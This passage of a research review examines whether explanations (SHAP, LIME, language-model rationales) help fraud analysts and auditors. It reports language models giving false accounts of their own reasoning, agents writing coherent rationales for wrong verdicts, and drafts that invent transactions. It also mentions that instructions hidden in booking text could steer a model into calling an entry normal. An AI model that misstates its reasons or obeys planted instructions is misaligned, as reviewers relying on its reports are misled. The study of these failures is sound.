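Amarasinghe and colleagues, who included several of the Feedzai researchers, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and payments they had not seen before. They restored the 15% fraud rate and used 500 payments per condition. Analysts could now escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. Two new conditions used deliberately bad explanations. One showed randomly chosen model inputs, and the other showed irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp or the last two digits of the IP address.

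The researchers also changed how they measured mistakes. At a 15% fraud rate, an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time while letting every fraud through. They therefore used a money-weighted error, which they call percent dollar regret. It is the share of the possible revenue that wrong decisions lose:

error = (0.8 · B + 3 · M) / (4 · L)

B is the value of the legitimate payments that the analysts blocked, M is the value of the frauds they missed, and L is the value of all the legitimate payments they reviewed. The 4 reflects an estimate that a customer who completes a purchase will later spend another three times its value. Missing a fraud costs three times its value, because the shop loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud. Blocking a legitimate payment costs 0.8 times its value, because the customer gives up on the purchase half the time (0.5)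 and one customer in ten never comes back (0.1 × 3 = 0.3).

Suppose analysts review 100 payments of $100 each, of which 15 are fraudulent. The 85 legitimate payments total $8,500, and the possible revenue is four times that, or $34,000. Each missed fraud costs $300, almost four times the $80 cost of blocking a legitimate payment. Approving everything would lose $4,500 on the 15 frauds, an error of 13.2% of the possible revenue.

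The weights are partly guesses based on the shop's data and conversations with the analysts. Amarasinghe and colleagues tried many other values, and no combination produced a significant difference between the conditions. They counted every escalated payment as a correct decision but added ten minutes for the senior colleague's work.

| What the analysts saw | Money-weighted error | Mean decision time | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated |
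|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| Details, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| Details, score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| Details, score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
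| Details, score and irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

In the repeat, the score made the analysts faster and more accurate, whereas in 2021 it had seemed to make them less accurate. The fraud rate can't fully explain the reversal, because the shares of frauds caught and legitimate payments blocked don't depend directly on how many frauds are in the sample, and both improved. With the score, the analysts caught 25% of the frauds and blocked 20% of the legitimate payments in 2021, so they were barely telling the two apart. In the repeat they caught 49% and blocked 12%. An unfamiliar mix of fraudulent and legitimate payments may have confused the analysts, or the 200 payments in the 2021 condition may have been too few for a reliable result.

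The higher accuracy saved little money. With the score, the analysts blocked fewer legitimate customers but caught the same share of frauds, and missed frauds are the more expensive mistake. The money-weighted error fell by only 0.6 points, which was not significant.

Explanations did not reduce the error further, and random features did about as well as real explanations. Analysts were significantly slower with TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter than with the score alone. The times apparently include the ten minutes added for each escalation. Without those minutes, analysts spent about 44 seconds on a payment with the details only, 38 with the score, 48 with TreeSHAP and 49 with random features. So most of the time saved by the score came from fewer escalations, and showing six extra facts added about ten seconds per payment, whether they were real explanations or random features.

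The number of frauds caught deserves more attention than Amarasinghe and colleagues gave it. Of the roughly 75 frauds in each condition, the analysts caught 37 with the score alone and about 29 with each real explanation method. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out that explanations made the analysts miss one more fraud in every ten.

### Surer, but not better

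After each decision, the analysts rated how confident they were. They felt sure in 12% of cases with the details only and 24% with the score. With explanations, the figure was 27% for TreeSHAP, 33% for TreeInterpreter and 36% for LIME, although the rise for TreeSHAP was not significant. LIME gave the highest confidence and also the highest money-weighted error. Analysts who were really more confident should have escalated fewer cases, but the escalation rate didn't fall.

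When the explanations contained random features and irrelevant facts, the analysts' confidence dropped back to about what it was with the score alone. They also rated the quality of the information lower than when they had seen only the payment details, though those details were still on the screen. They could clearly recognise a bad explanation, but their decisions were about as good as with a good one.

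These analysts clearly preferred one explainer, but their preference doesn't show how well they would decide with it. The ratings that anti-money-laundering professionals gave Na and colleagues' system have the same problem. The professionals said that with a plain list of features, they had to work out a suspect's intentions themselves. That sounds like a real burden, but nobody measured whether removing it improved their decisions.

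### How far to trust three analysts

Both experiments had only three participants, which is an obvious weakness. Amarasinghe and colleagues assigned payments to conditions at random, and an analysis that adjusted for differences between the analysts gave the same results. Still, the findings come from three people at one company. Larger experiments are hard to arrange because few firms have dozens of analysts doing the same job.

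The fixed order of the conditions is another problem. The analysts always started with the details only, then saw the score, then the explanations, with the random features and irrelevant facts last. Some of the time saved by the score may be due to practice. Practice should have made the later stages faster, so it can't explain why explanations slowed the analysts down. It might explain part of the rise in confidence, but then confidence should not have fallen back in the last two conditions. The fixed order also makes the comparison between real and bad explanations less reliable, because by the end the analysts had apparently learned to ignore the panel.

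The interviews afterwards support that last point. One analyst stopped using explanations that didn't make sense and found the work went much faster. Another read and checked the explanations carefully, perhaps more than in normal work. Analysts who used explanations daily would also get feedback on their mistakes, which none of the three received, and might learn over some months when an explanation is worth reading.

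*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) addressed the small number of analysts by replacing them with random forests. Each forest learned from 1,000 payments to predict fraud using the payment's 112 features, the score and, in three versions, an explanation. On 500 other payments, the money-weighted error was 9.7% without an explanation, 7.1% with TreeInterpreter, 8.1% with TreeSHAP and 10.3% with LIME. Each figure is uncertain by about two to four percentage points either way, so none of the explanations clearly helped.

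This result is unsurprising because an explanation is calculated from the payment and the model, so it adds little for a program that can use all 112 features. The simulation also can't detect overconfidence, because explanations can't persuade a random forest as they can a person. The random forest's predictions matched the analysts' individual decisions no better than the shop's original fraud score did.

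### Eight kinds of Shapley value

Perhaps the analysts had the wrong explanations. Shapley values depend on the background data that replace an absent feature, and Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested eight choices in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. They trained a small network to estimate the values for each variant, so all eight were equally fast and differed only in how they defined the values.

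The experiment's 37 participants, only five of whom were professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 reviews. The cases came from five datasets covering card fraud, consumer credit, home-equity loans, income and health in pregnancy. Participants saw the model's score and could look up the case's data. In most conditions they also saw a bar chart of the four largest shares and short reasons, such as "Age value of 70 is high". They chose "risk" or "no risk", then rated their confidence and said whether the explanation was clear. The researchers varied the explanation at random and included cases without one, which avoids the fixed order of the earlier experiments.

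The table gives odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, 1 means the same odds as with no explanation. For clarity, 1 is the average across the explanations.

| Variant | What stands in for an absent feature | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Mean baseline | The feature's average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform | Any value in the feature's range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
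| Marginal | Values copied together from random records | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | Each value copied separately from a random record | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | Values from records similar to this one | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | Values from an altered record with a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Filtered conditional | Values from records whose scores fall in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

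No explanation variant significantly improved accuracy, but three of them (mean baseline, conditional and counterfactual) multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 1.5. If a participant would feel strongly confident in a third of cases without an explanation, that would raise the share to about 43%.

The accuracy figures are imprecise. For the zero baseline, the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.5, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit or harm. But this is the third experiment in which explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the score alone, and its participants were not the same three people as before.

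The conditional variant raised confidence most, yet it gave the clerk Weber half the credit for a score that didn't depend on the clerk's name. The variant readers found clearest, joint-marginal, tests the model on many unrealistic records because it ignores every connection between features. How clear or reassuring readers find a variant evidently has little to do with the theoretical arguments over which one is right.

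Oliveira e Silva and colleagues then tested whether standard quality measures could predict what people thought of an explanation. One, the insertion test, adds the features in order of importance and records how quickly the model's certainty rises. Another, sparsity, measures how far the shares are concentrated in a few features, which should make an explanation easy to read. None of the measures was associated with higher ratings for clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. The filtered conditional variant did best on sparsity and the insertion test, but participants tended to find it confusing.

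As the researchers say, the measures are still useful for debugging. But they tested the measures against ratings, which their own results had shown to be a poor guide to accuracy. A measure that doesn't predict whether people like an explanation might still predict whether it helps them. This experiment couldn't show that, because the explanations didn't improve accuracy.

### When the model is wrong

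Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe the rise in confidence as a sign of automation bias, but participants can become more confident without changing their decisions. A direct test of automation bias has to count how often people follow wrong advice.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, ran such a test with 200 people recruited online. Participants judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000, with advice from a model. For 102 of them, the advice came with SHAP values. The model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered its input data until half of its advice was wrong.

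The researchers compared each person's own judgment with their final answer after the advice. On average, in every twelve answers, participants gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one about 1.0 times and corrected a wrong answer 0.6 times, so the advice left them slightly worse off. Participants had to form their own judgment before following the model, which is one of the safeguards that Matschak and colleagues recommend, but this evidently didn't prevent the harmful switches.

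One study argues that explanations have two opposing effects. A model that seems transparent makes people more critical of its mistakes. But people also consider it more competent and hold it more responsible for the outcome, so they follow it more often when it is wrong. In the study's statistical model, the harmful effect of perceived transparency (0.43 on a standardised scale) outweighs the helpful one (0.26), for a net harmful effect of 0.17.

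The link between explanations and harm is much weaker than this suggests. Showing an explanation raised perceived transparency by only 0.19, so its implied effect on harmful switches is 0.19 × 0.17, or about 0.03. The simple correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful switches was 0.105, which isn't significant with 200 people. Participants also rated the model after finishing all twelve tasks, so those who often followed it may have rated it competent to justify doing so. The experiment is better evidence that trust is associated with harmful switches than that explanations cause them.

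In *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Yao (2026) found that SHAP explanations made little difference to how often people agreed with a model's wrong answers. Seventy people judged whether 25 short news items were true or fake, before and after seeing the model's answer, which was wrong on ten items. When the model was wrong, participants' final judgments agreed with it in 85 of 140 cases (60.7%) if they saw only its prediction and in 86 of 140 (61.4%) if SHAP values also highlighted the influential words. In about 40 of these cases of agreement in each group, the participant had been wrong from the start.

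Across all items, SHAP raised confidence by 8.1 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 5.1 for the prediction alone. Final accuracy was 70.0% with SHAP and 70.6% with the prediction alone. The median participant spent four seconds on the screen with the highlights, hardly enough time to question them.

Yao also tried revealing the highlights a few at a time. Participants switched to the wrong answer in 31 cases when they saw the highlights this way, instead of 46, though the difference could be chance. A warning that the model might fail on satire or unfamiliar events lowered final agreement with wrong advice from 58.6% to 52.1%. It also lowered agreement with right advice from 94.3% to 87.6%, so it may just have made people more doubtful in general.

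Judging news items is very different from reviewing payments, but a trade report suggests that experience does not prevent explanations from making decisions worse. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes research with 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals, in which recommendations with reasons may have led to worse decisions than recommendations alone.

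### Explanations that people avoid

In all these experiments, the explanation appeared on the screen automatically, but at work a reviewer often has to open it. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, let participants choose whether to see it. They acted as loan officers for a US lender that was making real loans of $10,000, and a model predicted which borrowers would default. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% chose to see the predictions, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they could.

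Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than others to look at the prediction and less likely to look at the explanation, especially if they knew it might involve race or gender. The gap almost vanished when Chan replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details. Participants apparently had a reason to avoid the explanation, because those who learned that the model penalised women or non-white borrowers overrode its profitable recommendation more often.

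Fraud teams could easily create the same incentive. An analyst whose bonus depends on closing alerts quickly has good reason not to open a panel that might list the customer's nationality. If the bank logs which explanations its analysts open, it can at least find out whether this is happening.

### Where explanations could still help

The experiments at the online shop were a hard test for explanations. Experienced analysts reviewed familiar kinds of cases with every detail of the payment on the screen, and had to make one quick decision. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model had picked up signals the analysts would have noticed anyway, in which case an explanation adds little. Explanations are more likely to help where some of these conditions don't hold.

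An analyst facing an unfamiliar kind of fraud, or a new analyst facing any kind, might not know where to look, and a good explanation would narrow the search. But that analyst is also the least able to spot a bad explanation. In Holmstrom's warranty experiment, the auditors who knew least about warranties seemed to rely most on the model they couldn't inspect. Explanations could plausibly both help and harm inexperienced reviewers the most, and an average over the two effects would look like no effect.

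Explanations probably help more when alerts come without other context, as is common in audits. An analyst can learn something from a payment's delivery address and card history even without a score. A journal entry that combines an ordinary user with an ordinary account looks normal on its own, because it is unusual only in comparison with thousands of entries the auditor hasn't read. If that entry scores 0.97, the auditor can't see why, so the explanation "this user has never posted to this account" gives them new information.

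A simulation by Martin and colleagues offers some support. They gave the random forests only the score and six features from the explanation, without the payment details. With TreeInterpreter, the money-weighted error was 7.2%, compared with 7.1% when the forests also had the details. Removing the details raised the error from 8.1% to 9.7% with TreeSHAP, which may be due to chance, and from 10.3% to 15.2% with LIME. Six well-chosen features can apparently replace most of the 112, which could greatly reduce what a reviewer has to read. In interviews, however, the analysts considered nearly all features somewhat important for judging a payment legitimate, so they might be reluctant to work from a summary.

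Explanations should also help when the reviewer has information the model lacks. Chan's second experiment described a borrower with a two-year gap in employment, whom a model had labelled high risk. Participants said what they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason for the label. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent the two years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap was the reason, the label was probably wrong. But participants offered 25.6% less than before. They offered more (23.7%) only after someone had led them through the reasoning.

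Auditors often have information that the model lacks. For example, the detector that Schreyer and colleagues built flagged entries by users who had changed departments. An auditor who knows about the transfer can clear such a flag in seconds, but only if the explanation shows the user and the account together. Chan's result suggests that auditors won't necessarily realise how useful the explanation is, so firms may have to teach them to ask themselves whether they know something about the entry that is missing from the model's data.

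The analysts at the online shop asked for practical changes that don't require a new kind of Shapley value. They wanted to see how accurate similar explanations had been in the past and whether the reasons matched their team's earlier decisions. One suggested putting the important points in a single window to avoid scrolling and allow quicker decisions.

A test of these ideas should measure more than whether the reviewer reached the right verdict. *From Prediction to Explainable Provider Behavior Profiles for Fraud, Waste, and Abuse* (2026), a paper on health-care fraud, proposes having several analysts compare different forms of explanation without knowing which is which. They would record how long each case took to explain, what context was missing, and whether they had to request more data. These measures also suit the review of flagged journal entries, because an auditor must first decide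 what to check next.

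## Can a reason written by a language model be relied on?

Many newer systems pass the features behind a flag to a language model, which writes a paragraph in place of a list. Reviewers may well like these explanations, as the crypto professionals liked RDLI's prose, but their approval doesn't show that the explanations are true. How to check them depends on whether the model detects the anomaly itself, describes a flag raised elsewhere, or investigates a case and returns a verdict.

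### A detector that states its own reasons

*AuditCopilot* (Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can detect unusual journal entries from written instructions, without further training. For a real company's ledger, the prompt contains one transaction, its Isolation Forest score, statistics such as the median amount and the number of postings by the same user, and a list of warning signs such as round amounts. The model returns 1 for an anomaly or 0 for a normal transaction, with a short explanation.

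The researchers also ran a test on 5,000 synthetic entries, 50 of them anomalous:

| Detector | Anomalies found | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rules | 50 | 942 |
| Isolation Forest | 50 | 169 |
| Mistral 8B | 48 | 12 |
| Gemma 7B | 50 | 68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39 | 78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 50 | 466 |
| Gemma 2B | 49 | 685 |
| Mistral Small 22B | 49 | 711 |

Four in five of Mistral 8B's alerts were genuine, compared with fewer than one in four for Isolation Forest. (The paper gives Mistral's precision as 0.90, but that figure averages in its precision on normal entries.)

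However, the prompt for this test already contained a decision rule. The researchers supplied five warning signs for each line of an entry, such as a weekend date, and told the models to report an anomaly only if two or more applied. A few lines of ordinary code could apply this rule. The language models, all given the same rule, flagged from 60 to 760 entries. The rule is somewhat unclear about how to count signs spread over several lines, but most of the models must have broken it at least sometimes. If such a model explains an alert by citing the rule, an auditor has to recount the signs to check the explanation.

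The labels for the real ledger came from rule-based audit tests that the client had approved. The experiment therefore measured how well the models reproduced those rules and can't show whether they found fraud. Gemma 7B found 256 of the 329 labelled transactions with 32 false alerts, while Isolation Forest found 315 with 719 false alerts. Gemma's false alerts rose to 1,973 when the prompt left out the Isolation Forest score. The counts for that run add up to 5,300 transactions instead of 5,000, so the figure isn't exact, but the increase is large.

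That jump casts doubt on the explanations. The Isolation Forest score evidently determined many of Gemma's answers, yet Gemma was prompted to give a specific reason why the transaction is unusual. "A large round amount from a user who posts little" could be true of the transaction even if Gemma had mostly repeated the Isolation Forest's result. Changing the score in the prompt and rerunning the model would show whether it had. Kadir and colleagues did not score the explanations, and they acknowledge that the text may not reflect how the model decides. They also warn about instructions hidden in free-text fields. A clerk who wanted to conceal an entry could write a booking text that leads the model to answer "normal".

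Small language models can also give wrong accounts of their own behaviour. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) had four open models predict bankruptcies, loan repayments and lapsed professional licences from tabular data. They asked each model whether a feature would have a positive, negative or neutral effect, and compared the answer with the model's SHAP values. The answers matched for 25% to 57% of features, depending on the model and the prompt, while guessing would match 33%. Qwen 2.5 7B answered that its most important bankruptcy feature had a positive effect, although the SHAP values showed a strongly negative one. The researchers suspect that the models answer based on the feature's name, since "profit" sounds positive regardless of how the model uses the number.

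Those models predicted only slightly better than chance, so their SHAP values may have been noisy. Much stronger models now exist, but most of the models in the journal-entry study were similar in size and age to the weaker ones. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) sensibly treats a language model's explanation of its own output as an unverified claim and checks it against SHAP.

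### A report written to fit the verdict

In *FRACTION*, Soh, Hu and colleagues (2026) worked with ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, to build a system that writes reports on records already labelled risky or not risky. The language model receives a record, such as an online review, along with its label and the first 220 characters of linked records, such as other reviews by the same user. It can then choose which linked records to open. Its report contains a summary, an overall assessment, and sections on the text, the other data and the links.

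Another language model, GPT-5.5, scored the reports from 1 to 5. The criteria were whether the records supported the claims, whether the report used the links correctly, and whether it was helpful, consistent with the label and concise. FRACTION's weighted average was between 3.7 and 4.2 on the three data sets, while the best competing method scored between 2.6 and 3.0. Letting the model choose which linked records to read made the largest difference.

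This is good evidence that the system can write reports grounded in records. It doesn't test whether a report gives a detector's reasons, because the experiment has no detector. The model is given the label and asked to justify it. Soh and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean support from the records, so a report could get full marks for faithfulness even if it had nothing to do with why a detector raised the flag.

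The marking also rewards agreement with the label, even if the label is wrong. In the Amazon data, a review is "risky" if fewer than half of the readers who voted on it found it helpful. Nobody established that these reviews were fraudulent, yet the reports on this data set earned the highest marks of the three data sets, 4.17. The system would probably write an equally convincing report about an innocent customer whom a detector had flagged by mistake. Deliberately giving it wrong labels would be an easy way to test this.

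GPT-5.5's marks are uncertain. People marked 20 reports from each of the two review data sets, and their marks correlated with GPT-5.5's at 0.72 for Yelp but only 0.46 for Amazon. The study has no such comparison for its third data set, which covers companies that advertise and is the closest of the three to business risk control.

### An agent that overruled the classifier

An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a database search, before it answers. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) tested whether an agent could improve on a fraud classifier. The test used data from PaySim, which simulates mobile-money payments based on patterns in a real service. The data contain 6.36 million synthetic transactions, of which 8,213 are frauds.

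The classifier, built from boosted trees, at first reached an average precision of 0.998. This was suspiciously high, and Sharma traced it to the sender's balances. The sender's balance changed by the amount paid, to within one unit of currency, in 99.45% of the frauds but only 21.3% of the legitimate payments. In a real bank it should always change by that amount, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the simulator. Removing the column that measured the mismatch wasn't enough, because the trees could rebuild it from the balances and the amount. Sharma therefore removed the sender's balances altogether, and average precision fell to 0.768.

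A language model could have faithfully explained the original classifier's decision by writing that the sender's balance fell by exactly the amount paid, but that is not evidence of fraud.

Sharma then added graph features, such as the number of distinct senders to an account, which slightly lowered average precision on the full test set to 0.761. Adding an autoencoder's reconstruction error gave 0.766. Both additions improved the ranking of frauds among the 103,165 payments that were hard to classify, but average precision there was still below 0.014.

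Graph features did help with a planted pattern. Sharma added 40 fraud rings, each with five accounts and six transfers. The classifier with graph features caught all 39 planted transfers in the test set, and the one without them caught 30. The test was fairly easy, because other transfers from the same rings could be in the training data. On PaySim's own frauds, graph features lowered the share caught from 89.2% to 88.4%, a loss of about 14 frauds compared with the nine gained. They might still be worthwhile for a bank that expects organised rings.

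For the agent, Sharma selected 30 frauds and 30 legitimate payments to which a classifier had given scores between 0.2 and 0.8. The agent could look up four things:

- the transaction's details
- the classifier's score and its five largest SHAP values
- the links of the two accounts
- how far the payment lay from its nearest labelled frauds and nearest labelled legitimate payments

It then returned "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate", with a written rationale.

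The agent was right in 39 of the 60 cases (65.0%). A rule that flagged every payment the classifier scored at 0.5 or higher as fraud was right in 43 (71.7%). The agent and the rule disagreed in eight cases, and in each one the agent cleared a payment that the rule had flagged. Six of those payments were fraudulent and two were legitimate. The agent often gave a coherent rationale when it was wrong.

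In one of the errors, a cash-out of 411,566.70 went to an account that had an opening balance of zero and had received money from nine senders. The classifier scored it 0.677. The agent's rationale described this score as the strongest evidence and noted that the nine senders could be suspicious. It then concluded "not fraud" because the nearest legitimate example was closer (0.014) than the nearest fraud (0.072). The rationale appears to weigh several pieces of evidence, but this single comparison determined the decision. The comparison is also weak because legitimate payments vastly outnumber frauds, which makes a close legitimate match easy to find unless the two sets of examples are the same size.

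The difference between six errors and two corrections could easily be chance (p = 0.29), so the experiment doesn't prove that the agent made decisions worse. It does show that a coherent rationale was no sign of a better decision. The agent also never chose "escalate", even though Sharma had picked cases that the classifier was unsure about. Sharma devised a rule that sends a case to a person when the agent disagrees with a clear classifier score. The rule caught two errors, but Sharma wrote it after seeing the 60 cases it was tested on.

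The language model was Llama 3.3 70B, released by Meta in December 2024 and far weaker than the best models available now. Sharma ran it once, with one prompt. A current model would probably give less weight to the distances. It would still be limited because, as Sharma points out, all four tools draw on the classifier's own data. To beat the classifier by much, an agent needs evidence that the classifier lacks, such as the customer's account of the payment.

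The stored transcripts were still useful. Sharma found the fault by reading them, which would have been much harder with a bare verdict.

### How a paragraph hides a doubtful attribution

Suppose a language model receives the SHAP values from the earlier ledger example, which were 0.333 for the account, 0.333 for the user and 0.133 for the posting time. It might write, "This user has never posted to this account before", which is the real reason in that example. But it could also write, "The account is rarely used, and this user seldom posts entries." Both of those claims are false, but they fit the three numbers just as well. The reason can't be determined from the numbers alone, yet the model has to choose one to write a readable explanation. An auditor who sees only the numbers at least knows that the reason is missing.

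A counterintuitive SHAP value can also be a useful warning. If a SHAP table shows that a customer's long history with the bank raised the fraud score, an analyst may suspect a fault in the model or the explainer. According to *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), language models may reverse the sign of SHAP values that seem counterintuitive. The written explanation then seems plausible and no longer alerts the analyst to a possible fault.

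He and Martens (2026) measured such errors in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*. They had language models describe the four largest SHAP values behind each of 100 predictions, on subjects ranging from exam results to credit risk. In the worst of four runs with a DeepSeek model, about 30 of the 100 drafts misstated at least one feature's rank, direction or value. One draft about a student described weekend drinking as raising the prediction when it had lowered it. Llama 3.3 70B, the model in Sharma's agent, wrote the least accurate first drafts of the five models they compared.

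Most of these errors are easy to correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted the claims from each draft, a simple program compared them with the SHAP table, and Claude rewrote the faulty drafts. After two rounds, three faulty drafts remained. Adding a reviewer for the flow of the text lowered the accuracy of the ranks on four of the five data sets. In one case the reviewer suggested deleting "slightly" from a sentence about the most influential factor, because the word seemed to contradict the factor's top rank. The smoother sentence may have been less accurate, because the largest of several small effects is still small.

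He and Martens checked the text only against the SHAP values, so a paragraph could pass this check and still repeat a misleading attribution. A fixed template, such as "user: raised the score by 0.33", would never get a sign or value wrong. A firm that replaces the template with a language model should therefore have some evidence that the model's text helps its reviewers.

The money-mule system in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* gives its language model the ten largest of 280 SHAP values for each customer. It relies on prompt instructions and experts' periodic ratings of the text to limit errors. An expert rating the text is unlikely to catch a reversed sign without also looking at the SHAP values.

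### Tying each sentence to a record

Requiring a reference for every claim is one way to make a written reason checkable. In the eight-payer example, "Eight people each paid K 900" can be linked to eight payment records, and a program can compare the amounts. There is no record to cite for "K is probably a money mule", so a reader can see that it is an inference.

Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, built such a system for money-laundering alerts. For each alert, it collects a small set of numbered records, including payments, customer details, bank policies and similar past cases. The language model recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert. Every paragraph of its rationale must cite at least one record. The model must also list evidence against its recommendation and evidence that is missing. A program then checks that the cited records exist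 and that amounts and dates match, and sends faulty drafts back for correction.

A model can cite a record correctly even if that record had no influence on its recommendation. To test for this, the system removes an important cited record and runs the model again. The model passes if it stops citing the record and changes its reasoning or recommendation in the expected direction.

| Measure | No collected records | Collected records | Collected records and removal tests |
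|---|---|---|---|
| References to records that exist | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences whose cited record contains the names and figures mentioned | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Removal test passed | 39% | 57% | 76% |
| Rate of numerical errors | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| Rate of invented policy claims | 14% | 5% | 2% |

References make the text easier to check, though the first column is a weak comparison because that version never received the set of records to cite. A program can always detect a reference to a missing record, so the remaining 2% should never reach an investigator. In about a quarter of the removal tests, the full system still failed to respond properly when its key evidence was removed, so a reviewer who clicks on a reference and finds a real payment can't assume that the payment mattered.

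The full system also identified suspicious alerts better than a graph neural network, with an average precision of 0.75 compared with 0.69. Its language model could read policies and past cases as well as the payments, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Sharma's. The evidence is limited because Torres and colleagues used synthetic data, didn't name their language models, and had no investigator read the rationales.

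Uddin's system ties sentences to attributions instead of records. A statement about a suspicious payment needs a SHAP value above a set threshold, and a statement about a suspicious counterparty needs a large enough attribution share for a particular link between banks. This checks whether the detector used the payment, which a reference to a record can't show. But a sentence could describe the payment wrongly and still pass because the payment's SHAP value is high. A good system would also compare the stated facts with the records.

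Comparing similar cases is another way to limit what the text can claim. *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026) compares a payment with similar payments that received different fraud scores. The language model has to explain the difference in scores from the features that differ, and fixed checks then test its output. Sharma's agent also used similar cases, but only to see which was closer. A list of the differing fields would have given a reviewer something to investigate.

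### Drafts of suspicious-activity reports

The longest texts banks want from language models are suspicious-activity reports, which describe a possible crime to the authorities. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, estimates that the final stages of preparing one take 25 to 315 minutes. Much of the work is writing a narrative of who did what, when, where and how.

In *Co-Investigator AI*, Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025) first had language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 write drafts from raw case data. The drafts were reasonable for simple cases, but in complicated ones the models invented transactions and contacts between people, even when instructed to add nothing. Checking and correcting the drafts took as much time as the models had saved.

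They then built a system in which different agents identify the type of crime, gather evidence, write the draft and compare it with the evidence. Six experienced investigators at a payments company rated the results, giving average scores of 3.52 out of 5 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency. The paper turns these ratings into percentages and concludes that the system saves investigators around 61% of their time. But nobody timed the investigators, and the 61% is 3.06 divided by 5. By that method, the lowest possible rating, 1, would count as a 20% saving. A rating of 3.06 is barely above the midpoint of the scale.

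The published evaluation doesn't count the false statements in the drafts either. These errors can do more harm in these reports than in an internal alert. Banks must not tip off the customers they report, so a customer can't point out that a payment in the report never happened. The investigator who approves the draft may be the last person able to compare it with the bank's records.

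## What do auditing standards and financial regulators require of an explanation?

Auditors must record what they checked and what they concluded, and US supervisors want banks to test their models, but neither the auditing standards nor the US guidance for banks requires a reason for every flag. European Union law gives people a right to reasons for some automated decisions, but it regulates fraud detection less strictly than lending. An attribution such as "user: 0.33" can help a firm with each of these duties, but it doesn't fulfil any of them by itself.

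### Records that another auditor can follow

ISA 230, an international standard that national regulators adopt, sets the basic rule on audit records. The UK version is the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230 (Revised June 2016)* (2025), which applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2019. The audit file must allow an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand which procedures the team performed, what evidence it obtained, and how it reached its conclusions on significant matters. The team must also record which items it tested, who did the work and who reviewed it. Spoken explanations can clarify the file but can't replace missing records.

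The standard defines an experienced auditor as someone with practical audit experience and a reasonable understanding of audit processes, the standards, the company's business environment and the accounting issues in its industry. The definition doesn't require knowledge of machine learning. An auditor with only this background could learn little from "user: 0.333" unless the file explained what the number is a share of.

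Auditors don't have to document every matter they consider, so they don't need to write a reason for each entry in a list of 10,000 flags. For example, when a procedure selects all entries above a certain amount, the auditor can record the procedure's scope and the set of entries it covered. For an anomaly detector, the equivalent record would be the tool's version, its settings, the ledger it scored and the cut-off score.

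If auditors find information that conflicts with their final conclusion on a significant matter, they must record how they dealt with the conflict. When a tool raises more flags than the team can handle, the unexamined flags become written evidence of what the team didn't check. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, counts flagged anomalies that nobody properly follows up among the liability risks for audit firms.

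### Testing journal entries

The revised ISA 240 applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026 (IAASB, 2025), so a company whose financial year is the calendar year will first be audited under it for 2027.

The IAASB's revised standard requires auditors to ask people involved in financial reporting about unusual entries and to obtain evidence that the list of entries is complete. Auditors must then select entries made at the end of the period and decide whether to test others from the rest of the year. A detector can help with the selection, and the IAASB says outliers found by automated tools are one reason auditors might test entries from throughout the year.

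A list of high scores can't meet the other requirements. A detector can't flag an entry that is missing from its data, such as an adjustment that managers make directly in the financial statements. Auditors must select year-end entries even if none of them has a high score. They must also make some of their procedures unpredictable, and a firm that reviews the same detector's 100 highest-scoring entries every year is easy to anticipate.

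After selecting an entry, auditors may need to examine the supporting documents to find out its business rationale and whether it reflects what happened. The audit file must contain the results, significant judgements and conclusions. These requirements do not explicitly cover the reason for an anomaly score.

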